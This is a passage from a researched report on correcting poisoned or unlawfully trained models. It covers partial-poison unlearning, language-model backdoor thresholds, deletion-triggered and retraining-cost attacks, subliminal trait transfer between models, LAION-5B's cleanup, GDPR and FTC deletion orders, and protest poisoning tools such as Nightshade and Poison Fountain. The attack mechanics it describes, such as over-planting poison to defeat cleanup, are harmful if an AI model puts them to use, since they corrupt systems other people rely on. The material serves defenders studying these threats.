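and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one method than under the other. The best-tested versions work only on linear models. *IDSISA* describes a newer method by Koloskova and colleagues that covers neural networks by adding noise while fine-tuning on the remaining data. According to *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), certified methods usually need extra assumptions and carefully measured noise, which can limit how well large models perform.

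### When the defender has found only some of the poison

Bourtoule and colleagues didn't consider poisoning, because they regarded their guarantee as far stricter than fixing a poisoned model requires. They are right if the defender knows every poisoned example. If the defender misses some, the guarantee can hold while the backdoor keeps working, because the new model learns it again from the poisoned examples that remain.

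*Corrective Machine Unlearning* measured how much of the poisoned data a defender has to find. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same false label. They then deleted a random share of these images, from 10% to 100%, and retrained from scratch each time. Retraining did not help at all until they had deleted about 80% of the poisoned images. Even then, the 100 or so that remained were enough to do damage.

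When the researchers instead swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, retraining improved the model steadily as they removed more of the errors. This is probably because each wrong label on a cat competes with correct labels on similar cats. Few if any clean images contain a white patch, so almost nothing competes with the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues' thresholds show the same problem in language models. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents and the developer finds half of them. The 250 left are enough to restore the gibberish backdoor, so the developer could repeat the whole pretraining and get the backdoor back. In general, if a backdoor fails with t documents or fewer and the attacker has planted m, the developer can be sure that retraining will work only if the identified fraction is at least

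1 − t/m

With t = 100, the developer has to find 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 80% of 500 or 98% of 5,000. An attacker can therefore make retraining less reliable by planting more poison than the backdoor needs. The threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could be quite different for others.

When only part of the poison has been identified, some repairs that need less computation work better than retraining. Retraining discards the identified examples, whereas SSD, the method that shrinks suspect weights, uses them and doesn't train further on the contaminated data. The remaining poison only slightly affects SSD's estimate of which weights matter for ordinary inputs, because SSD averages over the whole training set.

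SSD succeeded against the patch with only 10% of the poison identified, but it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests. It failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues measured the ratio of each weight's importance for the identified examples to its importance for the data as a whole. With the patch, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while with the swapped labels none reached 200. Shrinking the outlying weights can disable a patch, but the effect of mislabelling isn't concentrated in a small group of weights.

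*Potion*, Schoepf and Foster's follow-up, addresses the loss of accuracy. A team that doesn't know how much poison there is can't easily tell when to stop repairing the model. Accuracy on the training data is misleading, because the data still contains false labels and a successful repair makes the model disagree with them. Schoepf and Foster instead track how often the model gives the identified poison its false label. They shrink more weights in small steps and stop once that rate has fallen to a fifth of its original value. They also changed how SSD measures importance so that it doesn't select weights based on extreme but unreliable estimates.

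They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, and with between 10% and 100% of the poison identified. Their measure was how often a model classified triggered images correctly, as a percentage of the result after retraining with all the poison removed. The averages were:

| Method | Usual tests | Only one poisoned image identified |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 18.2% |
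| Retraining from scratch | 40.7% | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | 18.2% |
| Schoepf and Foster's method | 93.7% | 68.0% |

The 40.7% for retraining is an average of very different results, with a standard deviation of 32 points. That fits a method that barely works until nearly all the poison is gone, then works well. Schoepf and Foster's method was also faster, taking about 11 seconds compared with 141 for retraining. But it did much worse in Mozafari and colleagues' tests, so a team can't count on getting 93.7%.

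A more recent method uses information that the developer saved during training. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, store the gradient of the loss over all the training data at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the remaining data gives the part that comes from the deleted data:

∇L(D_u) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D_r)

RELOAD updates the model once to reduce the influence of the deleted data, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, it corrected the model when the defender had identified only ten, even though the fine-tuning data still contained the other 90. On CIFAR-100, a slower method did better.

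All these experiments used image models, and the identified examples were usually a random sample of all the poisoned ones. A real defender might find only the crudest examples, which would be less representative of the rest. Goel and colleagues used two simple kinds of corruption and didn't test the repair against an attacker who had planned for it.

A team can use the known poison to look for more before choosing between repair and retraining. If 50 poisoned documents all contain the same odd string, a text search may find the other 450 poisoned documents, and then retraining without them works. The search doesn't help if the documents have nothing so obvious in common. Goel and colleagues cite results from learning theory suggesting that finding the rest may be impossible when the known set is small and the changes are hard to detect.

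### Attacks that exploit deletion and retraining

Deleting training data and retraining can trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who contributes two groups of training images. One group would make the model misclassify a particular picture, but the other cancels the effect, so a model trained on both appears sound. All the labels are correct, and the changes to the images are hard to see. Later the attacker asks the company to delete the second group, for example by invoking a right to have personal data erased. The company retrains from scratch without those images, and the new model misclassifies the picture.

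The company has followed the procedure correctly, and the guarantee still holds, since the deleted images no longer influence the model. But the deleted images had kept the other images harmless. In the CIFAR-10 tests, when the poison worked by itself, adding these images cancelled it at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% of the time for two others. The attacker can also choose when the attack takes effect. Di and colleagues give the example of a platform's image filter that begins to pass a damaging picture of a politician shortly before an election.

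The attack requires a lot of knowledge about the model, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small image classifiers. Randomly deleting some of the attacker's images didn't stop it. A company can reduce the risk by testing a model after each round of deletions as thoroughly as it would a new one, but the tests may not include the one picture the attacker is targeting. A sudden batch of deletion requests from related accounts is also a reason to check what else those accounts contributed.

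Marchant and colleagues studied an attack that makes deletion require more computation without making the model less accurate. They tested it on linear models with certified removal, where the system handles each deletion with a quick approximate update and adds to an upper bound on the total error. Once that bound exceeds what the certificate allows, the system has to retrain from scratch. The attacker contributes slightly altered data that adds much more to the bound than normal data would, and then asks the company to delete it.

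With a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, the system normally handled 132 deletions between full retrainings. Under attack it handled about 8. On the four data sets they tested, this number fell by between 67% and 94%, while accuracy hardly changed. The cost is easy to work out from an earlier finding that full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. If a quick update costs 1 unit, the average cost per deletion is normally

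(132 × 1 + 1,000) / 133 ≈ 8.5

and under attack it is

(8 × 1 + 1,000) / 9 ≈ 112

or 13 times as much.

Making a model less sensitive to individual examples lets it handle more deletions before it needs retraining, but reduces its accuracy. In one setting, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the number of deletions between retrainings under attack from 8 to 512 and lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%. Deletion methods that take the same time whatever the data contains, such as subtracting word counts, are immune to such attacks.

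Sharded systems have a similar weakness that doesn't require altered data. By the formula above, 50 requests to delete randomly scattered examples would make a company retrain 18 or 19 of its 20 models. Handling requests in batches limits the retraining, because the company retrains each shard at most once per batch. Newatia and colleagues note that organisations often batch requests already, sometimes over months, but the people who made the requests then have to wait for their data to be deleted.

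### Models trained on a faulty model's output

Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, so a fault can remain in the second model after the first is replaced. The way the fault spreads is sometimes obvious, as when a hospital trains a small, fast model to reproduce the scores of a biased health-care model. The small model learns the bias from those scores. Replacing the original model doesn't correct the small one, so the hospital has to produce new scores with the corrected model and retrain the small model on them.

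A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. In one version, they told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. Although the data didn't mention cats, the student sometimes named cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models from Alibaba and Google.

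*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model that had been told to love a certain animal reworded existing text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the reworded text raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text explicitly expressed dislike of the animal. A person or filter checking the text's meaning therefore couldn't detect the preference, and adding text that contradicts the preference may not stop the student from learning it.

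Suppose the old model has an unwanted preference and has reworded much of the web text in the training data. Deleting the original poison and retraining from random weights might not remove the preference, because the new model could learn it from the reworded text. The safest course is to use the original text or have a clean model reword it.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes that the effect is a general property of training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it trains small tables added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, ordinary pretraining on a faulty model's text may be much less risky than these experiments suggest. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models are hard to interpret.

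The experiments also dealt mostly with preferences, although earlier ones included misaligned behaviour. They don't show that a student would inherit a backdoor from a teacher that never encountered the trigger while writing the data. A developer who knows the trigger can test each student with it. If the trigger is unknown, the developer needs records of which model wrote which text to decide which later models to retrain. Without those records, the developer may have to treat every later model as suspect.

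## Whether the data can still be obtained and lawfully used

A team can retrain only if it still has suitable data and may lawfully use it. Often another company holds the original data, or part of it has vanished from the web, or the team has had to delete some of it. The law can also force a company to discard a model that works well because of how it got the training data.

### Who has the data

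A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually can't find out what was in the pretraining data, let alone correct it. LAION (2024), a non-profit that publishes image data sets for researchers, complains that the developers of GPT and Claude don't disclose their data or how they assembled it. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, don't disclose this either. If the fault comes from pretraining, the hospital can wait for the developer to fix it, switch to another model, or try a repair that doesn't need the original data, such as subtracting the corruption.

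A company can lose access to its own data too, and Mozafari and colleagues name privacy and licensing among the usual reasons. A clinic may have deleted patient records at the end of their retention period. A publisher may have licensed its archive for one model only, so training a replacement requires a new contract. An online shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels can't simply train a model on them, because EU law ties personal data to the purpose the company collected it for and puts conditions on any new use.

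Data sets that exist only as lists of web addresses shrink as links stop working. If 5% of the links fail each year, about 14% of the pictures are gone after three years, which is more than 800 million for a list of 5.85 billion links. A team that downloads the rest and retrains will get a model that differs from the old one for reasons unrelated to the fault. An attacker who bought an expired domain to serve poisoned pictures can also remove the evidence by taking them down after developers have downloaded them. Only the developers' own copies then show what the model learned from.

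### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of links to billions of captioned images, and Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on images from it. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, the Stanford team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. In a statement the same day, LAION (2023) said it had applied filters before publication. It also withdrew the data set.

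To avoid opening the suspect links, which might lead to illegal content, LAION's staff asked child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada for hashes of known abuse images and received about 16 million. They found illegal images by comparing these with hashes of the pictures in LAION-5B. LAION had computed the LAION-5B hashes in early 2023 as a precaution against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could swap the pictures behind the links.

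The comparison found 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the data set. LAION thinks more than half were already dead. No single list would have been enough, as the Stanford hashes matched 1,714 entries, the Canadian ones 1,129 and the British ones only 18, with some overlap. The lists could not catch images that none of these organisations knew about, so LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic filter had rated very likely unsafe and that contained suspicious words. That is roughly 29,000 entries for every known match, which is practical only for a very large data set.

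The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal, with about 5.5 billion entries. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries that were removed. Those include tens of millions of harmless entries, so the comparison doesn't identify which links lead to abuse images.

None of this changed the models already trained on the old list. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned data set but wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford team had called the most popular model for making explicit images, was still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company Runway ML removed it the week of the re-release, but people who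 had already downloaded it kept their copies.

Retraining on the list without those 2,236 links might not have solved the problem. In a 2023 report, Thiel wrote that the abuse images probably influenced the models, but also that a model can combine the concepts of children and sex. A model trained on plenty of legal pornography and family photographs might therefore still produce abuse images. LAION's stricter version should do more to prevent this, because it drops 176 million entries to remove most sexual content.

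### When people withdraw consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing has to be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If a company trains a model on a patient's record in March and the patient withdraws consent in June, the March training remains lawful, but a retraining run in July can't rely on that consent.

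Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for instance when a company used it unlawfully, or when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using it. Exceptions include data that a company needs for a legal claim or to meet another legal duty. Deleting a row from a database is simple, but it is harder to say whether the right also covers the weights of a model trained on the data.

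The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether by analysing the weights or by prompting the model. The assessment has to cover all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board doesn't accept that a model is anonymous merely because its weights are numbers. A language model would fail this test if it could be made to output a private phone number from its training data.

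The opinion then considers a developer who trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. If the model still contains personal data and the same developer deploys it, regulators have to judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, that company should have checked appropriately how the developer got the data, and regulators can take the quality of the check into account. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, and the unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. The developer may still face a penalty for the training.

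Regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the data set. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole data set or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. In deciding this, they can consider what the developer could do to correct the problem, and the opinion gives retraining as an example. A company may therefore have to retrain a model that makes no mistakes. An approximate repair is a weak remedy here because it reduces the data's influence by an amount that is hard to measure.

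### When missing consent blocks a correction

Consent also affects which data a team can add. Suppose a hospital's model serves a minority group badly, and the hospital asks every patient for permission to train a new one. It has 10,000 records, 500 of them from the minority. If 90% of the majority agree but only 60% of the minority do, perhaps because of bad experiences with the health system, the hospital can use 8,550 records from the majority and 300 from the minority. The minority's share falls from 5% to 3.4%. Respecting patients' choices therefore leaves the hospital with less data about the group it most needs to serve better.

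The hospital may not be able to measure the problem, because comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing each patient's ethnicity. The GDPR treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of data, and Article 9 forbids their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer that has avoided collecting ethnicity to protect privacy may therefore know that its model is biased but be unable to measure by how much.

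Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Developers must record where the data came from, examine it for bias and look for gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. As adopted in 2024, the article also lets developers use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems.

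The article lets a developer use data it already holds on patients' ethnic origin, but doesn't oblige anyone to supply it, so the 40% of minority patients who refused are still missing. The duty to delete the data also means the team can't repeat the test when the bias comes back in a later version.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs. It doesn't prescribe a repair, so retraining is one option among several. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

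### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than European regulators usually do by requiring companies to delete models as part of settlements. In January 2021 it announced such a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the complaint, the company took millions of faces from users' photographs, combined them with public data sets and used the result to develop facial recognition. It had also kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

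Everalbum had to delete those photographs, along with the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who hadn't given express consent. It also had to delete every facial recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photographs or videos. Deleting only the photographs would have let it keep the models and algorithms, which were the main thing it had gained from them.

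WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled with the FTC in 2022 over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without parental consent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data collected without consent, destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with children's data, and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. The FTC hadn't alleged that the companies had trained any model on the data, and nobody had identified one. The law firm takes this as a sign that such terms might become standard.

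Because of the words "in part", the order covers a model trained on ten million records even if only one came from a child. On a plain reading, it still covers that model after an unlearning method has removed the record's influence, because the company developed the model partly with that record. Only a model trained without the child's data clearly falls outside the order. The order doesn't require the company to train one, but the company has little choice if it wants to keep offering the service.

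The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about errors as well as consent. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters thousands of times, and did so more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Many of the pictures the system relied on were poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same. It also had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban probably protects customers more than the deletion does, since a new system built from equally bad pictures would make similar mistakes.

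More recent settlements have been milder. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match over allegations that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photographs in violation of its own privacy policy. The settlement bars both firms from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Its announced terms don't require either firm to delete any data or models.

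According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the facial recognition company Clarifai received OkCupid users' photos after asking for them in 2014. In April 2026 it told the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so it may have used them for years first, and an outsider can't tell whether deleting them cost the company anything.

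On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". Law360 reports that he kept all options open but wanted a remedy to solve the actual problem. The government has also put the older orders in doubt. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, tells the FTC to review its final orders and seek changes to those that "unduly burden AI innovation".

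Meador has a point that the remedy should fit the harm. Deleting a model is a good remedy when the company should not have used the data at all, because it removes the benefit and discourages other companies from doing the same. When the harm is a false accusation of shoplifting, deleting the model helps only if its replacement is better.

### Deleting data and keeping evidence

Engineers who trace poisoned data would like to keep every training example indefinitely, but privacy regulators want companies to keep less. In June 2026 the FTC gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, after a breach exposed the data of more than 10 million students. The company has to delete data it doesn't need and limit how long it keeps data in future, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).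 Alston & Bird reads the case as a warning to anyone who holds sensitive records. Deleting records protects them from theft, but it also prevents engineers from searching them for a trigger.

An attacker can exploit erasure requests. In the attack that Di and colleagues described, a contributor asks a company to erase harmless-looking pictures that were suppressing the effect of poisoned pictures he had also sent. If the company erases everything it knows about the harmless-looking pictures, it also destroys the best clue to who sent the poisoned ones.

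A provenance log is a partial solution. For each example, it records the source, the collection date, the licence or consent, a hash of the content and when in training the model used it. If a supplier turns out to have been compromised in May, the team can look up which examples came from that supplier and find the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them. Retraining from that checkpoint instead of from the beginning can save weeks of computing. For text that another model wrote, the log should also name the model.

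A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for all 5.5 billion entries of Re-LAION-5B would fit into about 180 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. If somebody later produces a poisoned file, the team can hash it and check whether the model was trained on it, even if it has deleted its own copy.

Nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, so a team that has kept only hashes can't compute influence scores, search for a pattern nobody has noticed yet, or retrain. An ordinary hash also fails to match a resized copy of the picture. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly, can match resized copies but sometimes match unrelated pictures too.

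Hashing also doesn't always make personal data anonymous. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds, so a list of hashed numbers is nearly as revealing as the numbers themselves. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A company that uses a key still has to justify keeping the log.

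The log is also limited by the detail in its entries. An entry may record that a page came from a respectable newspaper's website, but the poison could be in a reader's comment at the bottom of that page.

Some repair methods reduce the need to keep the data. With Newatia and colleagues' RELOAD, a company can erase the records first and correct the model afterwards, provided it still has the remaining data. A company could also rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, where it applies, to keep suspect examples in a restricted archive for a fixed period, but it would have to show why it needs each set of records.

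### Websites that turn crawlers away

A team that has lost its old data might collect new data from the web, but less of the web is open to it than a few years ago. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away from certain pages, though a crawler can ignore the request.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed popular training sets, including C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl. Within a year, robots.txt files had put more than 5% of C4's tokens completely off limits, and over 28% of those from the most important and best maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. This gap is awkward for developers who want to respect sites' restrictions, because a crawler can read robots.txt automatically but terms of service are written for people.

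Restrictions have continued to spread. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Among sites known for misinformation, the share was 9.1%. They counted sites, while Longpre and colleagues mostly counted tokens, so the figures can't be combined into one series, but both sets show restrictions increasing.

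The difference in refusal rates between reputable and unreliable sites may matter more than the overall rate. Suppose a collection draws on 1,000 reputable sites and 100 unreliable ones, and a crawler respects every refusal. If 60% of the reputable sites and 9% of the unreliable ones refuse it, 400 reputable sites and 91 unreliable ones are left, and the unreliable share rises from 9% to almost 19%. This example exaggerates the effect for any one crawler, because many sites refuse some crawlers and admit others. Still, a developer who retrains on fresh web data to remove poison could end up with worse data unless it pays for licences.

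Older copies of the same pages still exist in archives. Whether a developer may use them after a site's owner has withdrawn permission depends on the country and the site's terms. EU copyright law allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. A developer repeating a 2022 training run in 2026 will probably find that some owners have reserved their rights since the first run.

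### Poisoning as protest

Because robots.txt depends on goodwill, some people have looked for a way to make unwanted copying costly. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade (2023) for artists who don't want image generators to learn from their work. The artist runs a picture through the program before posting it. If x is a picture of a dog, a is a picture of a cat, and F gives the features that an image model extracts, the program looks for a change δ that minimises

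distance( F(x + δ), F(a) )

while keeping δ too small for people to notice much. The picture still looks like a dog, and its caption still says "dog", but to the model its features resemble a cat's. A generator that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt one prompt in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and the damage spread to related words. So few are enough because even a huge data set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. The researchers continued training a finished model, so their results are weaker evidence about full pretraining with a commercial developer's filters.

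Nightshade's makers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for licences looks attractive. This is the better argument for protest poisoning, because a developer who asks permission can get the clean originals and suffers no harm. But Foerster and colleagues (2025) presented LightShed, a tool that recognised Nightshade pictures 99.98% of the time in their tests and could also remove much of the change. Artists would get what they wanted if developers used such a tool only to discard the pictures, but they would lose their protection if developers cleaned the pictures and trained on them. Artists can't update pictures that somebody has already copied.

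Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, asks site owners to direct AI crawlers to corrupted text, including computer code with subtle mistakes. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the group's members work for major American AI companies, but outsiders can't easily check this. The organisers cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about machine intelligence and have the broader aim of damaging the models themselves, so a developer can't avoid the attack by paying.

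In Hacker News' *Poison Fountain* thread, one supporter compared the poison to copy protection, where companies that pay get clean data and those that take it without paying get spoiled data. Another argued that every month in which AI gets worse leaves more time to stop it, and a third looked forward to people losing trust in what language models write. A sceptic did not expect the poison to ever make the leading companies give up.

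The sceptic is probably right about the size of the effect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their models with 250 documents, all of which taught the same response to the same trigger. Miscellaneous mistakes have no common trigger and have to compete with correct text on the same subjects, so 250 documents would probably not be enough. Even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token training set would be 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. If only 4% of the pages got through the developer's filters, roughly the rate for Graf and colleagues' planted comments, the organisers would need crawlers to collect about 275 million. Developers can also run code and discard what fails its tests. There is no good public evidence that the project has made a commercial model worse.

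Planting a falsehood where a chatbot will find it is much easier. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search, because developers don't retrain their models overnight. Removing the page from the search results would fix the answers without changing the models' weights.

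If Poison Fountain worked, it would first harm the people who ask models for code, most of whom had no part in collecting the data. Large companies can afford better filters than university groups and small firms, so the poison might also hurt these smaller developers most. Corrupted pages also end up in public archives, where they can mislead someone trying to assemble a clean data set years later. A site owner who only wants to punish trespassers could reduce this harm by marking the poisoned pages off limits in robots.txt, so that crawlers that respect the file never collect them.
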